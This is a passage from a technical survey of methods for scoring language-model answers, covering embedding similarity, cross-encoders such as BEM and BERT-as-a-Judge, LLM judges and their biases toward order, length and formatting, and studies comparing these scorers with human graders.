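The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. *SEMSCORE* (Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024) uses this cosine to score language-model answers, with an existing bi-encoder and no further training. On 252 instructions, SemScore ranked 12 models almost as people did, with four of the 66 pairs in the wrong order, compared with seven for ROUGE-L. Many of those pairs were easy to rank because the models ranged from the original GPT-3 to GPT-4. The test also covers only system-level agreement.

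BERTScore compares the texts word by word. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, pair each reference word with the candidate word whose vector is most similar, and average the cosines to get recall. Precision works the other way round, and F1 combines the two as it does for ROUGE. With $x_i$ for the $k$ reference vectors and $\hat{x}_j$ for the $l$ candidate vectors, all scaled to length 1,

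$$R=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\,x_i\cdot\hat{x}_j,\qquad P=\frac{1}{l}\sum_{j}\max_{i}\,x_i\cdot\hat{x}_j$$

This is close to ROUGE-1 with partial credit for near matches, such as "imported" for "foreign".

Raw BERTScores fall in a narrow range, since even unrelated sentences get fairly high cosine similarities. Zhang and colleagues suggest measuring the average score $b$ of randomly paired sentences and reporting $(F_1-b)/(1-b)$. If random pairs average 0.80, a raw score of 0.90 becomes 0.50. This rescaling doesn't change the ranking of candidates.

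### Processing both texts together

For a cross-encoder, a program joins the candidate and the reference into one input, with a marker between them and another at the front. Attention then runs across the whole input, so every word of one text can affect the vector of every word of the other. The last step takes the final vector of the front marker, $v$, and maps it to one number:

$$\hat{y}=w\cdot v+b$$

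Training adjusts $w$, $b$ and the encoder's weights until $\hat{y}$ is close to the known score of each training pair. If the target is a yes-or-no verdict, another function converts $\hat{y}$ into a probability.

The advantage is clearest in the false Moon answer, where "twice" replaces "once". A cross-encoder can compare the two words directly, but a bi-encoder has to compute the candidate's vector without using the reference, and the effect of one changed word may be lost in the averaging.

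Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, compared the two designs on the same tasks. After training on both entailment data and similarity ratings, a BERT cross-encoder reached a Spearman correlation of 0.883 with human ratings on a standard test of sentence similarity, and the matching bi-encoder reached 0.854. After training on similarity ratings alone, the two were about level at this model size (0.843 and 0.847).

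The gap was larger on unfamiliar topics. The task was to rate the similarity of two arguments from online debates about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty. When the training data covered all three topics, the correlations were 0.748 for the cross-encoder and 0.741 for the bi-encoder. When the test topic was missing from the training data, they fell to 0.572 and 0.507. Reimers and Gurevych attribute this to the cross-encoder's ability to compare the two arguments word by word, while a bi-encoder has to place arguments on a new subject correctly in its vector space. This is probably the more relevant result for scoring model answers, which constantly involve new subjects.

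The drawback is that a cross-encoder cannot compute anything in advance. To find the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences, it has to process all 49,995,000 pairs, which Reimers and Gurevych estimate takes about 65 hours on one graphics processor. A bi-encoder only has to compute 10,000 vectors, one per sentence, which takes about five seconds.

Cross-encoders are therefore too slow to search large collections, but their speed hardly matters for scoring, because each candidate is compared only with its own reference. At the same speed, scoring 10,000 candidates would take about 47 seconds. A bi-encoder could reuse the reference vectors from one evaluation to the next, but as Risch and colleagues note, that saves at most about half the running time.

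### Similarity, entailment and correctness

The design determines how the two texts interact. What the score *means* depends on the training data, and people often confuse three different targets.

People rate sentence pairs for *similarity of meaning*, usually from 0 to 5. One sentence *entails* another if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second, and the usual labels are entailment, contradiction and neutral. *Correctness* is whether the candidate answers the question, with the reference as a guide.

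The table shows what an ideal scorer for each target would output for three answers to the Moon question. The reference is again "The Moon turns once on its axis in the time it takes to orbit the Earth."

| Candidate | Similar to the reference? | Does the reference entail it? | Correct answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Moon turns twice on its axis in the time it takes to orbit the Earth." | Very | No, they contradict each other | No |
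| "The Moon turns on its axis." | Partly | Yes | No, it explains nothing |
| "The Moon turns once on its axis per orbit, which astronomers call tidal locking." | Very | No, the term is new | Yes |

No two columns are the same. The top row shows the risk of using a similarity model to grade answers. Changing a number or adding a "not" leaves the topic and most of the content in place, so a person rating similarity can reasonably give a high mark, and a model that reproduced those ratings perfectly would still pass wrong answers.

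Cosine doesn't solve this. Contradictory sentences tend to have a high cosine because they usually share a subject and most of their words, although Aynetdinov and Akbik write that negative values imply opposite meanings.

Many other published cross-encoders are trained to predict whether a passage is relevant to a search query, but a highly relevant passage can still answer a question wrongly. *Evaluating cross-encoders for semantic similarity assessment in psychological questionnaires* (2026) tests both similarity and relevance models and lists them separately. A model's name usually indicates which kind it is, where "stsb" refers to a similarity benchmark and "ms-marco" to a collection of search queries.

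### Three early scorers and their targets

Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020), in *BLEURT*, trained a cross-encoder to predict human ratings of translated sentences. They had only a few thousand ratings for some of their tests, so they made 6.5 million practice pairs by altering sentences from Wikipedia. They used BERT to fill in gaps, translated sentences into another language and back, and deleted words. The model first learned to predict automatic signals for these pairs, including BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore and the output of an entailment classifier, and then trained on human ratings.

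On single sentences from a 2017 translation evaluation, BLEURT's scores had an average Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.625 with human ratings, compared with 0.580 for the best version of BERTScore and 0.324 for BLEU. Without the practice pairs, BLEURT's average was 0.598.

Sellam and colleagues warned that a scorer trained on ratings from 2015 might fail to separate the best systems of 2019. This is a disadvantage compared with formulas, which have no training data to go out of date. A change of task can be just as harmful. In Aynetdinov and Akbik's test on general instructions, BLEURT ranked the original GPT-3 first of 12 models, while people ranked it eleventh.

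Risch and colleagues designed their scorer, SAS, to measure similarity of meaning. They tested it on answers to questions about Wikipedia passages (SQuAD) and to general factual questions (NQ-open), and separated pairs of answers that shared words from those that shared none. The table shows Pearson correlations with human labels.

| Answer pairs | ROUGE-L | METEOR | Bi-encoder | SAS | A second person |
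|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, no shared words (566) | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| SQuAD, some shared words (376) | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| NQ-open, no shared words (3,118) | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.31 | – |
| NQ-open, some shared words (540) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.54 | – |

SAS has the highest correlation of the four scorers in every row, and on SQuAD its correlation is close to or above that of a second person. But each SQuAD pair consists of two *accepted* answers to the same question, labelled for how similar they are. In practice, a scorer has to compare a model's answer with a reference and judge whether it is correct. The NQ-open pairs test this, and SAS does much less well on them. On the 85% of NQ-open pairs with no shared words, SAS also has a lower Kendall's $\tau$ than METEOR (0.13 against 0.16).

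*Evaluation of Semantic Answer Similarity Metrics* (2022) likewise found that SAS performed worse than a trained version of BERTScore on those pairs, and that both were weak on names. Names are hard for similarity models because the wording of two names, such as "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens", may not show that they belong to the same person.

Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, aimed to measure correctness. By their definition, a candidate can replace the reference if it contains at least the same relevant information and adds nothing misleading or excessive. The relation isn't symmetric, because a candidate may improve on the reference. It also depends on the question, since "secondary school" is as good as "secondary school teachers" only if the question is which teachers are retiring.

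They collected about 23,000 human ratings under this definition and trained a BERT cross-encoder, BEM (BERT matching), on part of them. On the test set, BEM agreed with the human ratings on 89.7% of answers, compared with 73.0% for BLEURT and 70.3% for BERTScore. Two further comparisons support the definition. Making BEM symmetric lowered its accuracy to 84.6%, and leaving out the question lowered it by 1.4 points on the answers used for that comparison.

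BEM also depended less on the number of references. When Bulian and colleagues used one reference instead of all of them (three on average), the scores of three question-answering systems fell by about 7.5 points under word-overlap F1 and about 4 under BEM.

However, BEM was trained only on answers copied from a passage, which is a weakness when it scores language models' answers. In a small experiment with generated answers, it generally accepted extra detail, such as a middle name or a more exact date, even though the language model might have invented it.

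### BERT-as-a-Judge

The largest test of the approach so far is in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, April 2026), which collected answers from 36 open-weight models, ranging from 135 million to 70 billion parameters, on 15 benchmarks. Six of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, four ask for an answer from a given passage, and five are mathematics. The prompts told the models to finish with "Final answer:" followed by the answer.

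A large language model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, then labelled each answer correct or incorrect, given the question and the reference. The researchers used about a million of these labelled triplets (question, answer, reference) to train EuroBERT, an encoder with 210 million parameters, in about 20 GPU-hours. The triplets came from seven of the benchmarks, which left the other eight for testing only.

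Their baseline is a common way of scoring benchmarks. A program extracts the text after "Final answer:" and compares it with the reference, using exact matching for multiple-choice questions, ROUGE-L for passage questions and an equivalence checker for mathematics. They also tested LLM judges, including Qwen-3 14B and Gemma-3 12B, roughly 60 to 70 times as large as the encoder. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that match Nemotron's labels on eight of the benchmarks.

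| Benchmark | Extract and match | BERT-as-a-Judge | Qwen-3 14B | Gemma-3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (passages)* | 67.0 | 88.2 | 80.9 | 90.0 |
| DROP (passages)* | 77.0 | 88.2 | 89.5 | 92.5 |
| HotpotQA (passages) | 75.6 | 90.8 | 86.3 | 89.6 |
| SQuAD-v2 (passages) | 72.3 | 89.3 | 81.1 | 81.1 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 88.1 | 98.5 | 98.6 | 98.3 |
| GPQA (multiple choice)* | 68.0 | 93.5 | 95.3 | 92.5 |
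| GSM8K (mathematics) | 94.4 | 98.8 | 99.0 | 98.6 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 73.3 | 93.7 | 93.6 | 94.1 |

*\* Test only: no training triplets came from this benchmark.*

The encoder beats extraction and matching in every row, by 11 to 21 points on the passage questions, and is roughly level with the LLM judges. On the seven benchmarks that supplied its training data, it averages 95.7%, compared with 94.4% for Gemma and 93.8% for Qwen. On the other eight, it averages 92.8%, compared with 93.7% for Gemma and 92.9% for Qwen. Training on a benchmark therefore helps the encoder a little, but it stays close to the judges on benchmarks it wasn't trained on. It takes about 200 milliseconds to score an answer on a laptop processor.

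Including the question matters mainly on the passage benchmarks. Training the encoder without it lowered the score there from 89.2% to 84.2%, but barely affected it on the other benchmarks.

### How format and wording change rankings

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also measured how extracting and matching answers affected each model's rank among the 36. The program that does this can fail to find a final answer in the expected format, or it can find one and wrongly mark it as a mismatch.

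On the MATH benchmark, for example, the program couldn't extract a final answer from 92% of Llama-3 70B's responses because of their format. As a result, the model's measured accuracy was 73 points too low, and it dropped 16 places in the ranking.

On multiple-choice questions, the program nearly always found an answer from Qwen-3 32B, but matching lowered the model's score by about 23 points and its rank by almost 18 places. Gemma-3 4B's score on the same questions was almost exactly right, but it rose six places because other models lost points.

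On passage questions, most of the lost points come from wording. Gemma-3 27B followed the format every time and still lost 29 points, often because its final answers were longer than the references. The researchers also tried to save computation by using the encoder only on answers that the program couldn't extract. Accuracy on passage questions rose only from 73.0% to 75.2%, compared with 89.2% when the encoder scored every answer.

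The baseline could have been stronger, however. The default pass mark was 0.5 out of 1, which is strict for ROUGE-L. If the reference is "Paris" and the final answer is "in the city of Paris", precision is 1/5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.33, so the correct answer fails. Bulian and colleagues found that tuning the pass mark on training data raised the accuracy of word-overlap F1 from 76.0% to 82.9%, which halved BEM's lead. Tuning might well narrow the encoder's lead on passages too, although it wouldn't help catch an answer that contradicts the reference but shares most of its words.

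### Labels from a language model

BERT-as-a-Judge scores answers without an LLM judge, but it was trained on labels from one, Nemotron. Nemotron's verdicts are also the ground truth in the table above, so an encoder that copied Nemotron's mistakes would be marked correct for them.

The researchers checked the labels against 3,212 annotations by 11 people, and 97.5% agreed. They examined the 80 disagreements and attributed a third of them to answers that were open to interpretation and about a fifth to misreading by the human annotator. With $\rho$ for the agreement between people and labeller, and $A_S$ for a scorer's accuracy on the labeller's verdicts, they estimate its accuracy on human verdicts as

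$$A_H=(2\rho-1)A_S+1-\rho$$

For CoQA, where $\rho$ is 0.968, this lowers the encoder's 88.2% to 85.8%. The formula assumes that the labeller's mistakes are unrelated to whether the encoder agrees with it. That is doubtful, because the encoder was trained on the labeller's verdicts.

Even if the encoder copied all the labeller's mistakes, its accuracy would be $A_S-(1-\rho)$, or 85.0%. If the ROUGE-L baseline were also right in all of those cases, its accuracy would rise to 70.2%. The encoder would still lead by about 15 points, so shared mistakes can't explain its advantage.

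They could explain the much smaller differences between the encoder and the LLM judges. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the encoder agrees with the labeller on 99.7% of answers, while people agree with the labeller on only 96.9%. When agreement is this high, a difference of a point or two may show only which scorer is more like Nemotron.

Copying the labeller's mistakes can't by itself explain the encoder's eight-point lead over both LLM judges on SQuAD-v2, but the lead may partly reflect the encoder having learned the labeller's conventions. SQuAD-v2 includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, and a grader needs some rule for those. A 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen-3 trained on the same labels also beat the 14-billion-parameter version without that training on SQuAD-v2, by 84.9% to 81.1%.

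### BLEURT's low figures and the pass mark

BLEURT's results in the same study look very poor, at 23.5% on CoQA and 26.4% on GSM8K. Its base and large versions also have almost identical results, which is odd for models of different sizes.

According to the study's appendix, the 36 models answered 76.5% of the CoQA questions and 73.6% of the GSM8K questions correctly, so 23.5% and 26.4% of the answers were wrong. On all 15 benchmarks, BLEURT's accuracy is within half a point of the share of wrong answers, which is the accuracy a scorer would get by rejecting every answer.

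The likely cause is the pass mark of 0.5. The original BLEURT models were trained to predict translation ratings that had been standardised for each rater, so a typical score is around zero and 0.5 has no special meaning. In the example on the model page *BLEURT*, the large version gives "hi universe" a score of 0.002 against the reference "hello world". The candidates in the study were also often long chains of reasoning, which look very different from their short references.

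The figures therefore don't show whether BLEURT scores right answers above wrong ones. The same problem applies to JudgeLM 7B, a language model trained for judging, whose accuracy on GSM8K is 26.7% when scores above 5 out of 10 count as a pass.

By contrast, BERT-as-a-Judge's accuracy hardly changes over a wide range of pass marks, because most of the probabilities it outputs are close to 0 or 1.

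### Limits of the evidence

All 15 benchmarks have short, checkable answers, as does BEM's training data, so neither result is much evidence of how well these scorers would handle summaries or advice, where a good answer may share no facts with the reference. The model card for the published encoder, *BERTJudge*, lists only English, although the English-trained version stayed above 95% in all 12 languages in a preliminary test on one translated multiple-choice benchmark.

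The format of the training answers also matters. When models could answer passage questions in any form, an encoder trained on answers that end in "Final answer:" got 84.3%, while one trained on free-form answers got 91.6%. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues recommend the free-form version for general use.

Even on checkable questions, the encoder is less accurate on some sets of answers than its averages suggest. On the 30 competition problems of AIME 2025, it agreed with the labels on only 17 answers from Ministral-3 3B, while extraction and matching agreed on 24. The extraction program found no final answer in 26 of those 30 responses, presumably because many hit the length limit before the model finished reasoning.

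## The case for asking a language model to judge

A developer can switch an LLM judge from grading correctness to grading politeness by writing a new sentence in the prompt, whereas a cross-encoder would need new labelled examples and another training run.

The main argument for LLM judges is their flexibility. A judge can apply any criterion that a person can write down, and it can give credit for a correct answer in wording that nobody anticipated. Because it can work without a reference answer, it can grade a travel blog post or a piece of advice. It can also give reasons that a person can check, although the stated reasons may not be what produced the verdict.

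Zheng and colleagues illustrate this with a request for three examples of how the US Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life. One model mostly repeated that the money supply increases, while the other discussed interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4 chose the second answer and explained that the first was repetitive and lacked clear examples. ROUGE would be little use here, since a good answer could give three different examples from those in the reference.

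The verdict is reasonable, but GPT-4's explanation wrongly calls the second answer accurate. That answer states that the purchases may raise interest rates on mortgages and car loans, when they normally lower them.

### The MT-Bench study

LLM judging became common after 2023, largely because of MT-Bench. Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 questions for it, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding, and gave each question a follow-up. Six models, from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, answered them. GPT-4 then compared the answers in pairs, as did 58 people, mostly graduate students, who cast about 3,000 votes. The table shows how often two verdicts matched on the initial questions, excluding the follow-ups.

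| | Ties left out | Ties counted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 85% | 66% |
| Two people | 81% | 63% |
| Two random judges | 50% | 33% |

GPT-4's verdicts matched a person's slightly more often than another person's did. This can happen if GPT-4's verdicts are close to the majority view. They then differ from a person's only when that person is an outlier, while two people's verdicts can differ when either one is.

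The 85% figure leaves out every comparison in which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers swapped places, since those counted as ties. It also depends on which models are compared. Agreement was about 70% for closely matched models and nearly 100% for very unequal ones, and MT-Bench had many unequal pairs.

When people disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its reasoning. These people found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. GPT-4's reasoning may have covered things they missed, but a fluent argument can also persuade people of a wrong verdict.

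### What later checks found

Recent judges often match people closely when the criterion is narrow. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), LLM judges graded proposed laws on three stated criteria, and their $\kappa$ with the combined labels of five experts was 0.77 to 0.84. On each criterion, this was within the range of agreement between pairs of experts. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), the judge agreed with people 86.7% of the time on whether a response broke a given rule, compared with 88.9% agreement between people.

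Agreement can be much worse on questions of taste. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared stories by reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, with stories by other models. People preferred the reasoning models' stories 55.2% of the time, while the LLM judge preferred them 98.3% of the time. The same kind of judge had agreed strongly with people in an earlier study, so a judge validated on one generation of models may need checking again on the next.

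Judges can also be too lenient. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) had clinicians and four LLM judges decide whether medical answers handled uncertainty appropriately. On a sample of 50, the stricter clinician passed 52%, and each judge passed 14 to 32 percentage points more. Adding judges didn't help, because all four erred in the same direction.

### Failures that a general score misses

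Many practitioners have a more basic objection, that similarity scores don't measure the ways a particular product fails. Hamel Husain's *Are similarity metrics (BERTScore, ROUGE, etc.) useful for evaluating LLM outputs?* (2025), part of a collection of advice for engineers, argues that the scores are therefore not useful in most applications.

Husain's example is an assistant for estate agents. It might suggest a viewing that isn't available or confuse one type of client with another. An answer with either mistake can still closely resemble a good one. Husain recommends starting with *error analysis*, which means reading real outputs and recording what went wrong. Each common failure then gets its own test. A few lines of code can check a suggested viewing against the calendar. Code can't easily detect that the assistant has confused two types of client, so an LLM judge passes or fails the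 answer on that one point.

The argument is based on experience and a plausible example rather than an experiment, but it is convincing for live products, which rarely have a reference answer for each request. It only partly supports LLM judges. Husain would use code wherever code can do the job, and a judge with a vague prompt about overall quality could miss an unavailable viewing, as ROUGE would. Husain also makes an exception for search and recommendation, where similarity of meaning is close to what the developer wants to measure.

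### Questions the judge can't answer

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested how far a judge's own knowledge limits it when it has no reference answer. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions on business and finance with full reference answers, spending about an hour on each question and answer. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200, and three annotators marked each of the 1,200 answers as correct or incorrect. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers on which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

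Five of the six models then acted as judges. Each had also answered the questions, so Krumdick and colleagues could separate the questions a judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong. The table shows each judge's agreement with the experts ($\kappa$) when it graded one answer at a time.

| Judge | Questions it got right: no reference | With a human reference | Questions it got wrong: no reference | With a human reference |
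|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, the judges were little better than chance on questions they had got wrong themselves. A human-written reference corrected most of this weakness. Without a reference, their agreement with the experts was only fair to moderate even on questions they had got right. Agreement was higher when they had to pick the correct answer from a pair, at 0.65 to 0.79 for every judge except Yi.

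A judge can also write its own reference first, but this makes its judgments worse when the reference is wrong. In the pairwise test, GPT-4o's $\kappa$ on questions it had got wrong was 0.30 with no reference, 0.16 with its own and 0.83 with a human one.

The reference has to be correct, but a person doesn't have to write it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges had an average $\kappa$ of 0.69 when given human references and 0.61 when given GPT-4o's answers, which experts had verified. The average was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references that the researchers had deliberately made wrong.

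GPT-4 wrote the reference answers for MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 were wrong or used invalid reasoning.

A reference therefore helps both LLM judges and overlap metrics. ROUGE needs several references to cover different wordings, but one correct reference may be enough for a judge, which mainly needs the facts. With human references, even the weakest judge in the study beat every overlap metric, embedding model and reward model (a model trained to predict human preferences). Without them, some judges did no better than the overlap metrics.

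The judges in this study date from 2024, and current models can answer far more questions. But a benchmark for new models is informative only if it includes questions they get wrong, and a judge of similar ability will probably get many of the same questions wrong.

### Order, length and formatting

Some biases have nothing to do with knowledge, or with who wrote the answer. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured three of them in five models from 2024 and 2025, using pairs of answers built so that a fair judge should declare a tie. The bias score is

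$$b = P(\text{prefers the answer with the feature}) - P(\text{prefers the other answer})$$

A score of 0 means no preference on average. If the judge never declares a tie, a score of +0.76 means it picks the answer with the feature 88% of the time.

In the formatting test, the two answers in each pair had the same content, but one was in plain prose and the other was in Markdown, with headings, bullet points and bold type. In the length test, one answer was a longer version of the other with no new facts. The last column covers a control test in which the longer answer was more complete.

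| Judge | Bias towards Markdown | Bias towards length | Picks the complete answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 96% |

Formatting had the largest effect on four of the five judges, if Llama's two nearly equal scores are set aside. Some of the preference for Markdown could be legitimate, because headings and lists can make a technical answer easier to read, and the bias was much weaker for creative writing. But when two people judged 30 of the pairs, they chose Markdown only 57% of the time, while every model judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two people, one of them Soumik, are too few to settle how much of the preference is bias.

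Order bias is smaller than it was in 2023, but it still decides many close comparisons. Soumik concludes that it is now negligible, at 0.04 or less, but the test used pairs of identical answers, for which a tie is an easy verdict. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues' judges also returned a tie for identical answers, yet when the answers were only similar, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders just 65% of the time. Order also mattered in Soumik's own MT-Bench results, where requiring a win to hold in both orders raised the share of ties by 8 to 17 percentage points.

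Older judges could give style far more weight than accuracy. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) altered a model's answers and measured how much its score fell with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the score by 13%, while rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%.

*Auditing the Judge*, a November 2026 preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University, looks for features that explain why judges and people disagree, rather than starting from a fixed list of biases. It then takes comparisons on which judges and people agreed, adds one feature to an answer and records whether the judge's verdict changes.

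According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026), rewriting an answer as a comprehensive list reversed 28.6% of verdicts on average. Using a professional tone reversed 15.4%, and using technical jargon reversed 8.3%. For GPT-4o, the list format reversed 39.4%, and changes in length reversed 36.6% in a separate test.

These figures seem to conflict with Soumik's, where GPT-4o was the most neutral judge. This may be partly because Soumik's score averages out opposite preferences. GPT-4o favoured Markdown for factual questions (+0.40) and plain prose for creative writing (−0.45), which leaves an overall score near zero. A comprehensive list may also change the content of an answer, so some of the reversals could be justified.

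### How much the remedies recover

Soumik compared nine ways of reducing bias. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the judges agreed with the human labels under four of the conditions. "Swapped" means that an answer had to win in both orders, and "reasoning" means that the judge had to analyse the answers step by step first. "Combined" uses both and adds a rubric. MT-Bench has ordinary answers, and its human labels include many ties. LLMBar has pairs in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially attractive.

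| Judge | MT-Bench: plain | Swapped | Combined | LLMBar: plain | Swapped | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 76.0 | 83.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 78.5 | 83.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 87.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 60.0 | 70.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 62.3 | 76.4 |

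Swapping alone gained at most 4.7 points on MT-Bench. The combined method gained 11.5 points for Claude and 7.5 for Flash, but almost nothing for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Soumik advises against swapping on data like LLMBar, where it lowered every judge's agreement. But this drop comes from the scoring, because swapping can only keep a verdict or turn it into a tie, and every tie counts as an error when one answer is always better. Some of the lost verdicts were correct only because the better answer was in the favoured position. Developers can use a tie as a sign that a person should look at the pair.

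Better agreement with people doesn't always mean less bias. The combined method increased the preference for longer answers in four of the five judges, and Soumik found no method that reduced it consistently. Step-by-step reasoning cut the formatting bias from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. A simpler remedy is to strip the formatting from all answers before judging, unless the developer wants to grade formatting too.

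Length can also be controlled statistically. In a simple version, a program fits the judge's verdicts on answers A and B to

$$\log\frac{P(\text{A wins})}{P(\text{B wins})} = q + \beta\,(\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B)$$

and then sets the length difference to zero, which leaves $q$ as the estimate of the difference in quality. The risk is that a longer answer may be better *because* it covers more, in which case the correction removes some real quality too. *Auditing the Judge* uses a regression to remove several biases at once. EconoTimes reports that it corrected about 31.8% of the preference shifts that bias had caused, which leaves roughly two-thirds in place.

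Another approach is to give each criterion to a separate judge, so that good presentation can't raise the mark for accuracy. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google recommends this, along with comparing at least two different models and checking their agreement with experts using a chance-corrected measure such as $\kappa$.

Some remedies introduce their own bias. Zheng and colleagues raised GPT-4's consistency between the two answer orders from 65.0% to 77.5% by adding three examples of good judging to the prompt, but they warned that the examples might introduce new biases. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) found such a bias in a judge that accepted or rejected answers to questions about videos. When most of the example verdicts were acceptances, the judge accepted 83% to 86% of answers, 20 to 30 percentage points more than people did.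 When most were rejections, or the two were evenly mixed, its acceptance rate stayed within 2.5 points of the human rate.

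## Which scorer agrees with people, and on which tasks

Each kind of scorer agrees best with people in at least one study. On trivia questions, a large LLM judge agrees with people far better than word matching does. On German law exams, METEOR agrees with human graders about as well as an LLM judge does. When people compare a chatbot's reply with one a person wrote, a plain cosine between two vectors can do better than both.

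Much of this conflict comes from differences between the studies. They asked people different questions, about answers that varied in different ways.

### One right answer or many

A good judge agrees with people more than word matching does, even on questions with one short answer, where word matching should do best. *Judging the Judges: Evaluating Alignment and Vulnerabilities in LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), not to be confused with Soumik's study of nearly the same name, uses 400 questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset with short accepted answers. It reports agreement with people as Scott's $\pi$, which corrects for chance much as $\kappa$ does.

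Llama 3 70B reached 0.88 agreement with people. Exact matching reached 0.47, and a program that only checked whether the answer contained the reference reached 0.64. Small models could do worse than that program, with Llama 3 8B at 0.60 and Gemma 2B at 0.26. These models are long out of date, and even at the time, the newer Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.78.

In a conversation, many different replies can be acceptable. For *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) hired professional script writers to write conversations, such as a chef guiding a beginner through a recipe. Language models then wrote their own versions of the next turn, and five annotators rated how closely the content of each version matched the writer's.

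The researchers compared 12 scorers with these ratings. They repeated the test on two other sets, LLM Arena (questions to chatbots) and Topical-Chat (casual conversations between people). The table shows some of the correlations. The last row shows results for a linear regression that combines the automatic scores and was trained only on the scripted conversations.

| Scorer | Scripted conversations | LLM Arena | Topical-Chat |
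|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of text vectors | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| LLM judge, yes or no | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| LLM judge, 1 to 5 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Combination | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

A different single scorer agrees best with people on each of the three sets, even though the annotators followed the same instructions for all of them. Differences between the references probably explain part of this. In LLM Arena, the reference is a chatbot's answer, and two chatbots often choose similar words, which suits ROUGE. In Topical-Chat, the reference is what one person happened to say next, so a reply with the same content may share few of its words.

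The judge's figures aren't strictly comparable across rows, because Subasic and colleagues used Pearson's correlation for numerical scores but other coefficients for yes-or-no and categorical ones. The judge's prompt also left out a rule the annotators had, that a reply containing everything in the reference but wordier could get at most three out of five. But when the judge was given the annotators' full instructions, its correlation fell from 0.40 to 0.36.

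The annotators also judged whether each reply was a reasonable way to continue the conversation, ignoring the reference. On the scripted conversations, none of the 12 scorers had a correlation above 0.17 with these judgments. This is discouraging, because a reply's reasonableness is close to what a user would care about. But the test was hard, because the annotators found well over 80% of every real model's replies reasonable, which left little variation to predict.

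### Answers that follow a template

The best evidence so far for scoring answers by counting words comes from law exams. *BenGER* includes 15 German exam tasks with three solutions each, one by a person working unaided, one by a person using AI, and one by a language model. Three reviewers graded each of the 45 solutions out of 100 without knowing who or what had written it. The table shows each scorer's correlation with the reviewers' average grade. If a scorer covered fewer than 45 solutions, the number it covered is in brackets.

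| Scorer | 30 solutions by people | 15 solutions by models | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge (GPT-5.4-mini) | 0.76 | 0.64 | – |
| METEOR | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| BLEU | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| ROUGE | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| MoverScore | 0.87 (7) | 0.85 | 0.85 (22) |
| BERTScore | – | 0.59 | 0.59 (15) |
| Sentence similarity | 0.53 (7) | −0.01 | 0.32 (22) |

(MoverScore measures how far the word vectors of one text would have to move to match those of the other. Sentence similarity is the cosine from a bi-encoder.)

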